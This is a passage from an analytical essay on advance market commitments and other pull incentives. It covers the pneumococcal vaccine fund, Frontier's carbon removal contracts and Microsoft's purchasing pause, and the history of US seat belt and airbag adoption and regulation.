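In March 2010 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth, each promised 30 million doses a year. Each promise was 15% of the target, so each company secured 15% of the $1.5 billion, or $225 million. The fund adds $3.50 to the price of each dose until that money runs out, after about 64 million doses, or slightly more than two years' output. Each company receives $7 for each of those doses and $3.50 for each of the remaining 236 million it promised. If it sells them all, its revenue is about $1.3 billion, of which the fund pays less than a fifth. Gavi and the recipient countries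 pay the rest, with the poorest countries contributing 20 cents a dose.

The scheme guaranteed fewer purchases than its name suggests. A company had to deliver its 30 million doses a year if countries wanted them, but UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20% of that amount in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, a total of 13.5 million doses out of 300 million. Snyder and colleagues argue that the buyer should carry more of this risk, because Gavi can do more than a manufacturer to help countries introduce a vaccine. A later deal suggests that manufacturers value such guarantees. In 2013, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, Gavi provided a financial guarantee covering 80% of Pfizer's contracted doses for three years, in exchange for a price cut to $3.40 and then $3.30.

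### Did the commitment work?

Supply rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million six or seven years later. By 2018 nearly half the children in Gavi countries were receiving the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), estimates that the vaccine saved 752,000 lives in these countries over 11 years.

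It is harder to say how much of this the commitment caused. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million in extra capacity, but the evaluation finds that they had planned at least part of it beforehand. GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore before it signed its first contract, though it may have been counting on the money donors pledged in 2007.

The main evidence is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported that vaccine over a similar period without an advance market commitment. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder divided coverage in Gavi countries by worldwide coverage for each vaccine. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. In *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal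 Vaccines* (2015), Boston Consulting Group counted 53 Gavi countries that introduced the pneumococcal vaccine within six years, compared with 19 for the rotavirus vaccine.

This is weak evidence that the commitment sped up adoption, since the two vaccines differed in many other ways. Snyder and colleagues had already noted that a shift in funding priorities and early doubts about safety in developing countries may have slowed the rotavirus vaccine. The pneumococcal vaccine had a strong WHO recommendation and an earlier campaign to make governments aware of the disease. By March 2015 Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion of its ordinary budget on the pneumococcal vaccine, more than the $851 million that the fund had paid out. Donors had chosen pneumococcus partly because it killed so many children, which would have made countries want the vaccine anyway. The final evaluation found that few national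 decision-makers had heard of the commitment, so if it sped up adoption, it did so indirectly, for example by making more doses available.

Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. They reply that the vaccine was such good value, at about $83 per year of healthy life saved, that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption justified the fund. That is a good argument for spending money on the vaccine. It is a poor one for spending it through this mechanism, because ordinary purchases with the same $1.5 billion might have done as well. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were more severe, however, which is what one would expect if the commitment did lead companies to build more capacity. (Three of the economists behind these studies, Kremer, Levin and Snyder, also helped to design the scheme, as did Berndt.)

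The pneumococcal vaccine ran short too. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), a briefing by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, reports a shortfall of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. UNICEF contributed to the shortage by ordering less than its forecasts called for and holding back money to attract a third manufacturer and increase competition. Boston Consulting Group concludes that GSK and Pfizer expanded less aggressively as a result. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, didn't join until 2020, five years later than planned, when the scheme was ending.

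### The price, and India's late start

MSF argues that donors overpaid. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and their prices fell by only about 15% in a decade. The Serum Institute then offered its vaccine at $2 a dose. MSF adds that the designers set the original price without reliable information about what the vaccine cost to make.

Kremer and colleagues answer that the price had to be high enough for companies to take part, which could be well above the cost of production. A company might fear that a low price for Gavi would lead richer customers to demand one too, including the US government, which was paying $137 a dose. Offering too little is also a worse mistake than paying too much, because it may leave children without a vaccine rather than waste some money.

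Kremer and colleagues compared the $3.50 price with a hypothetical offer of $2. If donors could have spent the savings on years of healthy life at $1,638 each, the average annual income per person in Gavi countries, then $3.50 was the better offer as long as the risk of companies refusing $2 was above 1.5%. If a healthy year cost only $150 elsewhere, that risk would have to exceed 25%. The second case is plausible, because the pneumococcal vaccine cost less than $150 per healthy year. They also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed in the scheme as prices fell. Donors probably overpaid, but in 2009 they could not have known how low a price they could safely offer.

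India, by far the most populous eligible country, was another disappointment. It did not introduce the vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states, which is a major reason coverage in Gavi countries remained below half. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the 20-cent contribution may have been a mistake. Even if the money had good alternative uses, waiving the charge everywhere would have been worthwhile if it increased vaccinations by 5%. They estimate that full Indian participation would have increased vaccinations by 53%, so a one-in-ten chance of persuading India would have been enough to justify the waiver.

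This shows that free doses would have been a reasonable gamble, but it doesn't show that the 20 cents held India back. The final evaluation describes such decisions as complex and specific to each country. A government also has to understand the benefits of a new vaccine and pay for things like cold storage, and subsidies to manufacturers do little to help with either.

### Close and distant targets

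The pneumococcal vaccine was a technologically close target. When donors chose the disease, both companies had vaccines in late-stage trials and mainly needed to build enough manufacturing capacity. Kremer and Glennerster originally had in mind distant targets such as a malaria vaccine, for which scientists still had to do most of the research.

A commitment for a distant target has to be larger, because it must repay years of research as well as a factory. It is also harder to write, because a description written ten years ahead may leave out something that turns out to matter, while donors can describe a vaccine in late trials quite precisely. The country's contribution therefore also tests whether anyone wants the product. If genetic engineering had wiped out malaria-carrying mosquitoes in the meantime, countries would not pay even 20 cents for an excellent malaria vaccine, and the donors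 would owe nothing. Designers of the proposed prizes for AI safety would likewise have to describe a result that nobody has yet achieved.

Reserving money for latecomers to encourage competition may lower the price of an existing vaccine, but it shrinks the reward for being the first to invent a new one. Kremer and Glennerster preferred to concentrate the reward on a single supplier and rely on the price cap to protect buyers, though such a contract may be hard to enforce over decades.

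The pneumococcal scheme offers little evidence on how well commitments encourage research. Its final evaluation found no sign that the scheme brought new vaccines to market sooner, although it did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which lowered costs. MSF considers the choice of disease a flaw from the start, because a vaccine already existed. The designers never expected the scheme to speed up research on the two leading vaccines. The Serum Institute's delay is more informative, because the company ran into technical and legal difficulties despite having a Gates Foundation grant and the prospect of a subsidy.

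Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might bring larger benefits overall. A commitment to a distant target also costs little unless someone succeeds, but politics favours close ones. A company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment and for specifications that exclude its rivals, while a research group with an early idea has much less at stake. Politicians want a success while they are still in office, and a malaria vaccine might arrive three elections later. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments at once, so that the close targets provide early successes while work on the distant ones continues. Others have since adapted such commitments to less mature technologies, as in Frontier's carbon removal fund.

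### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, using both push and pull funding. On the push side, it supported companies' research, and the National Institutes of Health spent more than $200 million on related science. On the pull side, it signed purchase contracts worth $29.2 billion, nearly 20 times the pneumococcal fund. Pfizer's contract promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, which they did in December 2020.

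In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) think the purchase contracts probably sped up both research and distribution. With a buyer already committed, companies could start manufacturing before trials ended. Unlike Gavi, the government set no common price cap and negotiated a different price for each order, which suggests that it cared more about speed than cost.

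Warp Speed is better evidence for combining the two kinds of funding than for purchase promises alone. Companies already knew that demand for a COVID-19 vaccine would be enormous, so the contracts may have given them little extra incentive to develop one. They could move quickly because public money had supported the underlying science for decades, including work on the tiny fat particles that carry the vaccine's genetic material into cells.

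## Carbon removal: companies buying a public benefit

A company that pays to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air gets only the same tiny improvement in the climate as everyone else, whereas a solar panel gives its owner electricity and a vaccine protects the child who receives it. Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Policymaking and governance*, call carbon removal a public good that "generally lacks a natural market". Solar cells had early niche markets in calculators and remote telephone equipment. Carbon removal has hardly any, so it is a hard test of what early adopters can do.

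Buyers do get a credit for each tonne, which they can set against their own emissions when they report on a climate pledge. But much cheaper credits are available. *Voluntary demand for CDR* (carbon dioxide removal), by Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), puts the average 2025 price at $17 a tonne for forestry, $136 for biochar and $593 for direct air capture. Biochar is a kind of charcoal made from plant waste and usually mixed into soil. Direct air capture uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air for burial.

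A forest can burn down and release its carbon, so some companies pay more for storage that lasts. Others also want to get the market started. Shopify, an e-commerce company, began buying removals in 2020, and its chief executive said the way to start demand was "intentionally overpaying" (quoted in Grillo, 2025, *CDR at 'The Chasm' (Part 1 of 2)*).

### Frontier's two contracts

In 2022 Shopify joined the payments company Stripe, Google's parent Alphabet and others to launch Frontier, a fund with $925 million to spend on carbon removal by 2030. Its founders borrowed the idea of an advance market commitment from the fund for pneumococcal vaccines. That fund offered every manufacturer the same terms, whereas Frontier agrees a price with each supplier and can pay more for a less mature technology.

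Frontier's *Apply*, a guide for suppliers, describes two kinds of purchase. In a prepurchase, Frontier pays about $250,000 to $1.5 million upfront to a team that has little more than laboratory results. Frontier doesn't get the money back if the technology fails, so a prepurchase works much like a grant. Offtake agreements are contracts to buy future output at an agreed price if and when it is delivered. They are typically worth $10 million to $50 million and make up most of Frontier's spending. The supplier has to raise the money to build its plant, but it can show investors and lenders that it has a customer.

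Vaulted Deep, a Houston company that injects organic waste into deep wells, has had both a prepurchase and an offtake agreement. According to Latitude Media, the prepurchase, for just under 2,000 tonnes, helped the company raise $8 million in 2023. The following year it signed the offtake agreement, for 152,000 tonnes at $58.3 million, or about $384 a tonne. That price let it operate wells inherited from another industry, which were less cost-effective than the ones it planned to build. Its chief executive valued Frontier's vetting more than the size of the first order, because other customers and investors treated the vetting as a mark of quality.

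Frontier assesses a technology's potential as well as its current performance. It wants methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years and could eventually remove over half a billion tonnes a year for less than $100 a tonne. A supplier seeking an offtake agreement also needs results from a real-world pilot and a detailed engineering estimate of its costs. Frontier also asks whether its purchase would speed the supplier up, which is a question about additionality, the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy.

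### Many contracts, few deliveries

By October 2026 Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal, according to its *Progress* dashboard. The average price was about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the total, and Frontier warns that some deliveries may never arrive. At the average price, the delivered tonnes would be worth about $34 million.

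Deliveries are speeding up, with more than two-thirds coming after November 2025. Prices have not started to fall. The contracts Frontier added in that period averaged about $415 a tonne, which is far above $100 and higher than the $363 average for earlier contracts. The mix of technologies varies from year to year, so the increase doesn't prove that any one method became more expensive.

The learning curve suggests one reason, since producers gain no experience from a signed contract until they build and run something. Solar manufacturers also spent decades improving much the same product, while carbon removal companies are trying more than 20 approaches, so each approach gets only a small part of the experience.

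In June 2026 Frontier announced that buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, the clothing company H&M Group and the AI developer Anthropic were committing another $915 million (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). It did not disclose how much each would pay. Frontier now plans to concentrate on about 10 to 15 projects, with contracts lasting eight to ten years and running as late as 2040, though it will still make some small purchases from newer companies.

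### When one company is most of the market

Frontier is the second-largest buyer, but Microsoft has bought about 20 times as much. In 2020 Microsoft promised to become carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Its emissions then rose as it built data centres. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Microsoft had bought 78.5% of all publicly disclosed tonnes of long-lasting removal. Rink works for CDR.fyi, which tracks the market and sells data about it.

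That month, Microsoft employees began phoning suppliers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said the company was pausing purchases. One of them said Microsoft staff had given financial reasons. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) added that at least three developers had lost contracts they were still negotiating.

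Microsoft denied that it was leaving the market. In S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026), its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, said that the company might adjust the pace or volume of its purchases and that this was "not a change in ambition". CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026) reports that by June Microsoft was saying its earlier purchases might already be enough to meet its target. It still signed a deal that month with the Indian company Alt Carbon for nearly 37,000 tonnes (Servan, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*, 2026), about a thousandth of what it had already bought.

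These accounts are compatible, because a programme can continue while buying almost nothing new. For a supplier still negotiating, that is much the same as the programme ending. A company that buys to meet a target has a reason to stop once it expects to reach it. Suppliers with signed contracts were safer, and an executive at another company told S&P Global that deals already well advanced had mostly gone ahead.

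The other buyers are growing in number and size but cannot fill the gap soon. Rink finds that purchases by buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year between 2021 and 2025, a 40-fold increase overall. AllMind's *Microsoft Reaffirms Commitment To Carbon Removal Strategy* cites CDR.fyi's figure of about 3.2 million tonnes for these buyers in 2025, which implies a starting point of only about 80,000 tonnes in 2021. Microsoft bought more than eight times as much as all of them together in 2025.

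The market looked better in early 2026. *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026* reports that in the first three months Microsoft contracted for 1 million tonnes and more than 113 other buyers contracted for 1.3 million. But that quarter ended before the news of the pause, so these figures don't show how the pause affected the market. In September, Google announced its largest removal deal yet, with a company that spreads crushed rock on Brazilian rice farms, according to BusinessGreen's *Google inks its 'largest ever' carbon and methane removal deal* (2026).

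Suppliers also varied in how much they depended on Microsoft. Buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier had signed for only 17% of the tonnes under contract, but they received 90% of the tonnes delivered. They mostly bought from plants already running, while Microsoft's orders were largely for plants not yet built. CEEZER, which runs a platform for buying credits, notes that Microsoft had signed with only 39 of the 259 suppliers on CDR.fyi's list. Microsoft's absence might barely affect a small biochar producer, but it would probably matter to a developer trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars to build a plant.

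### Buyers want removals they can check

Buyers can't see how much carbon dioxide has been removed, so they depend on whoever measured it. This was already a concern because researchers had found serious flaws in many older carbon credits. In a survey Rink describes, buyers said they would refuse credits for storage that might not last 100 years, and they also gave high priority to a supplier's openness and reputation.

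Carbon removal is much easier to measure with some methods than with others. A biochar plant can weigh its product and test how much carbon it contains. Enhanced rock weathering, the method in Google's Brazilian deal, is harder to measure because the crushed rock reacts with carbon dioxide and water in the soil over years, and some of the resulting carbon washes away into rivers. The supplier has to estimate the total from soil samples and computer models.

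Methods based on plant material, including biochar, made up 96% of the tonnes bought in 2025. Rink attributes this partly to relatively clear measurement, but also to lower building costs and accessible prices. Good measurement helped to sell removals only when the price was acceptable too. With direct air capture, a meter can measure the gas as it goes underground, although someone also has to count the emissions from the facility's energy supply. Yet purchases of direct air capture fell from about 843,000 tonnes in 2024 to 238,000 in 2025, according to Johnstone and colleagues. Sales of enhanced weathering fell from 365,000 to 198,000 tonnes, even though it cost about a third less.

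When measurements are uncertain, Frontier pays for fewer tonnes. If a supplier's best estimate is that its rock removed 10,000 tonnes, but Frontier is confident of only 8,000, it pays for 8,000. The supplier can therefore earn more by measuring better. Frontier says that when it started, there were no independent registries or measurement rules for permanent removal. Registries have since verified deliveries from all the main methods. However, the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a scientific assessment, warns that most measurement rules rest on a common framework, so one wrong assumption could affect them all.

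Paying only for what is easy to verify can hold back methods that might remove more carbon. Frontier does not buy biochar, the method that produces most of today's deliveries, because it does not meet the fund's criteria. Frontier thinks that making seawater more alkaline, so that the sea absorbs more carbon dioxide, could eventually remove over 10 billion tonnes a year, but this is much harder to measure. If every buyer waited for reliable measurements, nobody would pay for the trials that make better measurement possible. Frontier's prepurchases and research grants are meant to fund work at that stage. Buyers of safer AI could face the same problem if they paid only for the kinds of safety that auditors already know how to test.

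### What voluntary buyers achieved

Frontier says there were about a dozen carbon removal companies in 2022 and that there are hundreds now. Its members signed the first commercial deals for several methods, including enhanced weathering and waste injection. Four of the first seven companies to get offtake agreements had begun with prepurchases from Frontier or Stripe, so some companies have moved from a small trial to a larger order.

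It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Frontier. Governments and private investors were also funding carbon removal in the same years, and there is no similar industry without such a fund to compare it with. Vaulted Deep's chief executive called the fund "wildly catalytic", but she may be biased because Frontier is her company's customer.

Actual removal has grown much less than the contracts. The 2026 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* estimates that the newer methods removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2023. Biochar led the growth. Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, roughly 1% of the total. The assessment also finds that recent increases were only 20% of the capacity projects had promised.

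Judging Frontier on tonnes alone would be unfair, since it buys early versions of technologies in the hope that a few will become cheap. So far it has mainly bought evidence about which methods work and what they cost. That was probably worth paying for, and offtake agreements limit the loss if a project fails. But better evidence does not give anyone a reason to buy removals by the million tonnes. Frontier thinks the world would eventually need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on removal, while its members have committed $1.8 billion in total.

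### Turning to governments

Frontier now wants every deal to have a plausible source of long-term demand, such as a law that requires polluters to pay for removal or a government that buys it. Suppliers also expect to rely more on such demand. *A global analysis of expected revenues from carbon dioxide removal* (Kozian, Ellensohn and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 senior leaders of removal companies in 17 countries. Voluntary buyers were the companies' main source of revenue in 2024, but the leaders expected compliance markets, in which companies buy removal to meet a legal obligation, to become a larger source by 2030.

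The largest plan is the European Commission's proposal of July 2026. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations, factories and other large polluters must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. Sxcoal's *EU unveils historic ETS carbon removal compliance market framework* reports that the Commission would auction an extra 250 million allowances between 2031 and 2040 and use the proceeds to buy 250 million tonnes of removal. Polluters could emit more, but the removals would cancel out the extra emissions. At first, the Commission would buy removals only from direct air capture and from plants that burn or process biomass and bury the carbon dioxide.

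Grey (2026), in *What the EU ETS proposal means for carbon removal*, notes that the industry has delivered just over 1.6 million tonnes of durable removal so far. The plan could therefore transform the market if the auctions raise enough money. If an allowance sold for €100 and removing a tonne cost €300, the proceeds would pay for only a third of the tonnes. Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026), in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU*, judge that the proposal gives too little incentive to scale up the technology.

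It may also come too late for many suppliers. In Rink's survey, more than 70% of those looking for finance wanted it within three to six months, but the EU would not start buying until 2031. Britain plans to admit removals to its own trading system in 2029. Canada has moved sooner, setting up a standing offer in November that covers 19 domestic projects (Ranevska, 2026, *Canada Launches Landmark Carbon Removal Procurement, Listing 19 Approved Suppliers*). A standing offer makes ordering easier but does not oblige the government to buy anything. Rink doubts that public policy will replace Microsoft's demand before 2029.

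Legal obligations are harder to abandon than a company's pledge, but governments change their policies too. *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (Schumer, 2026) describes how the United States, once a leader in funding carbon removal, delayed a federal purchasing prize and cancelled several direct air capture projects. Suppliers who had counted on the federal government and Microsoft saw both pull back within about a year.

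## Seat belts and airbags: selling safety to car buyers

Carbon removal is hard to sell because the buyer gets almost none of the benefit. A seat belt should be much easier to sell because it protects the person who pays for it. Yet American car makers insisted for decades that "safety doesn't sell". Their favourite evidence was Ford's advertising campaign for its 1956 models, but it is weaker evidence than they suggested.

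### Ford's 1956 campaign

According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, Ford fitted every car with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts. The belts therefore added about $9, although Ronan elsewhere puts a front pair at about $30 including installation. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. By March 1956 it was going back to advertising style and power.

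Ford's share of the American market rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, a bad year for the whole industry, but the campaign is usually described as a flop. The Henry Ford museum describes it that way in its note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* (1955). *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) repeats a complaint attributed to Henry Ford II about the head of the Ford Division: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Chevrolet did outsell Ford, but it had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own.

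Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence of what customers wanted. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and about 14% ordered belts (another count gives 11%). By comparison, only 4% of Ford buyers chose power steering in its first year. Ford ran short of belts because suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to make 1,000 a day.

Ford sold safety equipment but didn't clearly sell more cars because of it, so Ronan's conclusion that safety did sell needs qualifying. Extra car sales mattered to Ford because it supplied the belts and padding at cost. It budgeted roughly $35–45 in safety advertising for every customer who ordered belts, several times the price of the belts.

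Ronan also estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. This assumes that everyone would otherwise have had belts and worn them. Long after belts had become standard equipment, fewer than 20% of people in cars used them, according to *Auto Safety Regulation*, an economic study of the later airbag rules, so the true number of deaths must have been much smaller.

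Customers who wanted belts also had trouble judging them. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tried 39 brands in 1956, and 26 failed, including belts sold as options for Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A car makers' committee led by General Motors (GM) had just opposed a national standard for belts, calling it premature.

### Volvo's free patent

In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap, and let its competitors use the patent for free. Arbel, who wants governments to reward AI companies for similar behaviour, credits this decision with helping to make Volvo one of the best-known car brands in the world. Volvo says such belts have saved more than a million lives.

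Giving the design away removed one obstacle for other car makers, but they still needed a reason to install it. American law did not require belts in new cars until nine years later, and by Arbel's own account it took decades for three-point belts to become universal. Saving the million lives credited to Volvo therefore depended heavily on the laws that made car makers fit belts and drivers wear them. It is also hard to tell how much the free patent helped Volvo's sales, since the company was advertising its own safe cars at the same time. The story is good evidence that a firm can share a safety invention without ruining itself, but weaker evidence that other firms will adopt the invention just because it is free.

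### General Motors tries to sell airbags

GM was the first company to sell airbags to the public in any number. It offered them for both front seats on some Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles in the 1974 to 1976 model years, at $225 to $315. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that GM sold slightly more than 10,000, though it had initially expected to sell 300,000 or more and had bought equipment to make over 100,000.

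People at the time disagreed about whose fault this was. Dealers blamed the price. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, said that GM's normal way of calculating costs would have put the price at about $100. A *Wall Street Journal* survey in 1976 found that many dealers knew little about airbags, rarely mentioned them and sometimes talked customers out of them. GM replied that it had made a film for showrooms, advertised in the 20 largest markets and charged less than the airbags cost to make.

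GM lost money on every airbag, which helps to explain its weak sales effort. Customers also had doubts. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), based on interviews with dealers and customers, concluded that sellers would first have to calm people's fears about airbags. GM's failure is therefore weak evidence of how many airbags a willing seller could have sold at $100.

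### The rule that kept changing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for car safety, had wanted since 1970 to require protection that worked without the driver having to do anything. Its first attempt led to cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants buckled up. Many owners disconnected the wires, and Congress abolished the requirement in 1974.

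In January 1977 the government tried a voluntary deal instead, which NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) describes. GM would build 300,000 cars with airbags and Ford 140,000, at an expected extra price of only $100 for both front seats. Three insurers would give the buyers 30% off their medical cover. But the contracts released the car makers if the government made automatic protection compulsory. A new transport secretary made it compulsory that June, with a final deadline of the 1984 model year, and the companies withdrew from their commitment to build the 440,000 cars. The Reagan administration then repealed the requirement in 1981, before it had taken effect.

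The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal in court. In June 1983 the Supreme Court found the repeal "arbitrary and capricious", partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. The government had to reconsider, and in July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule. Car makers had to put automatic protection in 10% of their 1987 models, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all of them in 1990. The rule would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts.

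Dole did not insist on airbags because she feared a public backlash and did not want to discourage other inventions. Car makers could also use automatic belts, which wrapped around people as they sat down or closed the door. A car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars towards the quota, but most companies chose the belts, which NHTSA estimated would add $40 to the price of a car, compared with $220 for a driver's airbag or $320 for airbags across the front.

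Customers disliked automatic belts. Many designs fastened only the shoulder strap, and people who forgot to buckle the separate lap belt could be in more danger than they realised. Abeles and colleagues think that requiring airbags from the start would have made them cheaper sooner, because factories would have made more of them. In hindsight, that is probably right, but nobody had much experience with airbags in 1984. *Auto Safety Regulation* had found very large benefits from automatic belts for their cost and only mixed results for airbags.

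### Five thousand government cars

During the litigation, the federal government began buying cars with airbags. The General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, joined NHTSA in ordering 5,000 Ford Tempos, an ordinary compact car, of the 1985 model year with driver's airbags. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), an audit for Congress, found that the order did not appear to give the supplier an undue advantage over its competitors. In 1987 the government bought another 1,500 Tempos for $12 million, or $8,000 for each complete car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. The Defense Department also bought 300.

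NHTSA reported in a letter that by March 1989 the airbags had inflated in 167 crashes, with no severe or critical injuries. The cars counted included 539 police cars to which the agency had added airbags. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* looked at the first 112 crashes and found that 103 of the drivers had minor injuries or none. The airbags had gone off only twice without a crash, which was useful to know because Ford itself had once warned of a pillow bursting into the driver's face at 60 miles an hour.

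The orders were much too small to make airbags cheap. A 1988 study, based on taking a Tempo system apart, estimated a retail price of $815 if Ford made 25,000 a year and $258 if it made 350,000. The government instead paid for an engineering project and a trial. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a paper on the design, explains that engineers adapted several key parts from a 1981 experiment to a smaller production car. Abeles and colleagues say the federal order helped start Ford's sales to the public. Soon afterwards, Ford offered the airbag to ordinary customers for up to $815 and sold 10,000 to 12,000 in the first year without advertising it, though it was still losing money on each one.

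### Insurers' discounts

Insurers had more to gain from safer cars than almost anyone. In 1973 Allstate offered 30% off medical cover for GM's airbag cars, but this had little effect on sales. In 1988 the insurer USAA offered customers $300 for buying or leasing a car with an airbag, and offered salespeople prizes such as cruises for selling one.

The discounts were smaller than they sound because they applied only to the part of the premium that covers injuries. NHTSA estimated that a driver's airbag would save its owner $44 to $104 in insurance over the life of the car, well below the option's $815 price and even the $220 that the agency expected at high volume. An insurer can't keep offering discounts that exceed its savings on claims, so discounts could never have paid for the airbag. Abeles and colleagues find the discounts' effect in later years poorly understood, though they think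 the insurers' approval reassured customers. Insurers probably did more through lobbying and the lawsuit that revived the rule than through discounts.

### From rare option to standard equipment

In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would put driver's airbags in all its new cars by 1990. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought airbags as president of Ford in the 1970s, but now he appeared in television commercials with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers. By the 1990 model year, one-third of American companies' cars had airbags, compared with 6% of Japanese companies' cars sold in the United States. Two years later the Japanese companies were slightly ahead.

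This table uses the sales figures in Abeles and colleagues to show how quickly the change happened.

| Model year | Cars with automatic belts | Cars with driver's airbag | Cars with passenger airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 1989 | 40% | 6% | 0% |
| 1990 | 65% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 1991 | 62% | 37% | 0.9% |
| 1993 | 29% | 59% | 15% |
| 1995 | 0% | 93% | 83% |

In December 1991, Congress passed an airbag requirement as part of the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act. At least 95% of the cars each company built from September 1996 had to have airbags for both the driver and front passenger, as did all cars built from September 1997. The deadlines for light trucks were a year later. More than a third of new cars already had a driver's airbag when the law passed, and nearly all had one before the first deadline.

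Mannering and Winston (1995) argue that the market for airbags worked. They find that car makers offered airbags because customers would pay for them, and that customers would pay more as they heard about real crashes from friends and the news. They estimate that people would have paid $331 for a driver's airbag in 1991 and $512 in 1994. They conclude that the case casts doubt on the value of safety regulation.

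Everyone Abeles and colleagues interviewed in the industry disagreed, saying that regulation came before demand. The timing supports them. By 1990 a car maker could no longer sell a car with only ordinary belts, so the choice was between an airbag and an automatic belt that customers hated. Chrysler's head of federal affairs said the company made airbags standard because of the rule, since there was little point in selling as an option something every car would soon need. The stories customers heard also came from cars that the rule and the government's orders had helped put on the road.

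Passenger airbags are the clearest evidence that the 1991 law worked. Fewer than 1% of new cars had one when Congress passed it, and 83% did four model years later. Customers' good experience with driver's airbags must have helped, but it had not persuaded car makers to fit passenger airbags before the law.

Airbags also appeared in Britain, which had no airbag rule. In 1991 and 1992 BMW, Mercedes and Volvo offered them there as options for around £750, or about $1,300. A market without regulation could evidently supply airbags to people buying expensive cars, but the American rules put them in cheap cars as well.

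### What crash-test ratings could show

NHTSA began publishing the results of crash tests on new cars in 1979. It crashed each car into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, faster than the legal standard required, so that shoppers could compare models that had all met the standard. Published scores were not enough to create a market for airbags, since hardly any new car had one for years after the tests began. NHTSA introduced simpler star ratings with the 1994 models, when four-fifths of new cars already had a driver's airbag.

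Ratings may still have led car makers to improve things that no rule covered, and they gave buyers better information than advertisements did. But a rating covers only what the test measures. The front-seat dummies were the size of an average man, so a car could earn a good score without anyone learning what its airbag would do to a child.

### The children in the front seat

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second. The federal standard required testing it with an unbelted, man-sized dummy in a crash at up to 30 miles an hour. The bag had to open with great force to catch a heavy, unbelted body in time. That force could kill someone who was small or sitting very close, even in a minor collision.

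Between 1990 and 2003, airbags killed 231 people in low-speed crashes in the United States. Of these, 119 were children and 23 were infants, and many of the adults were small women. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003, far more than they took. But most of the people saved were adults, and many of them would have survived if they had worn an ordinary seat belt. Evans (2004), a critic of the whole programme, estimates in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* that airbags reduced total road deaths by almost 5% in 2003.

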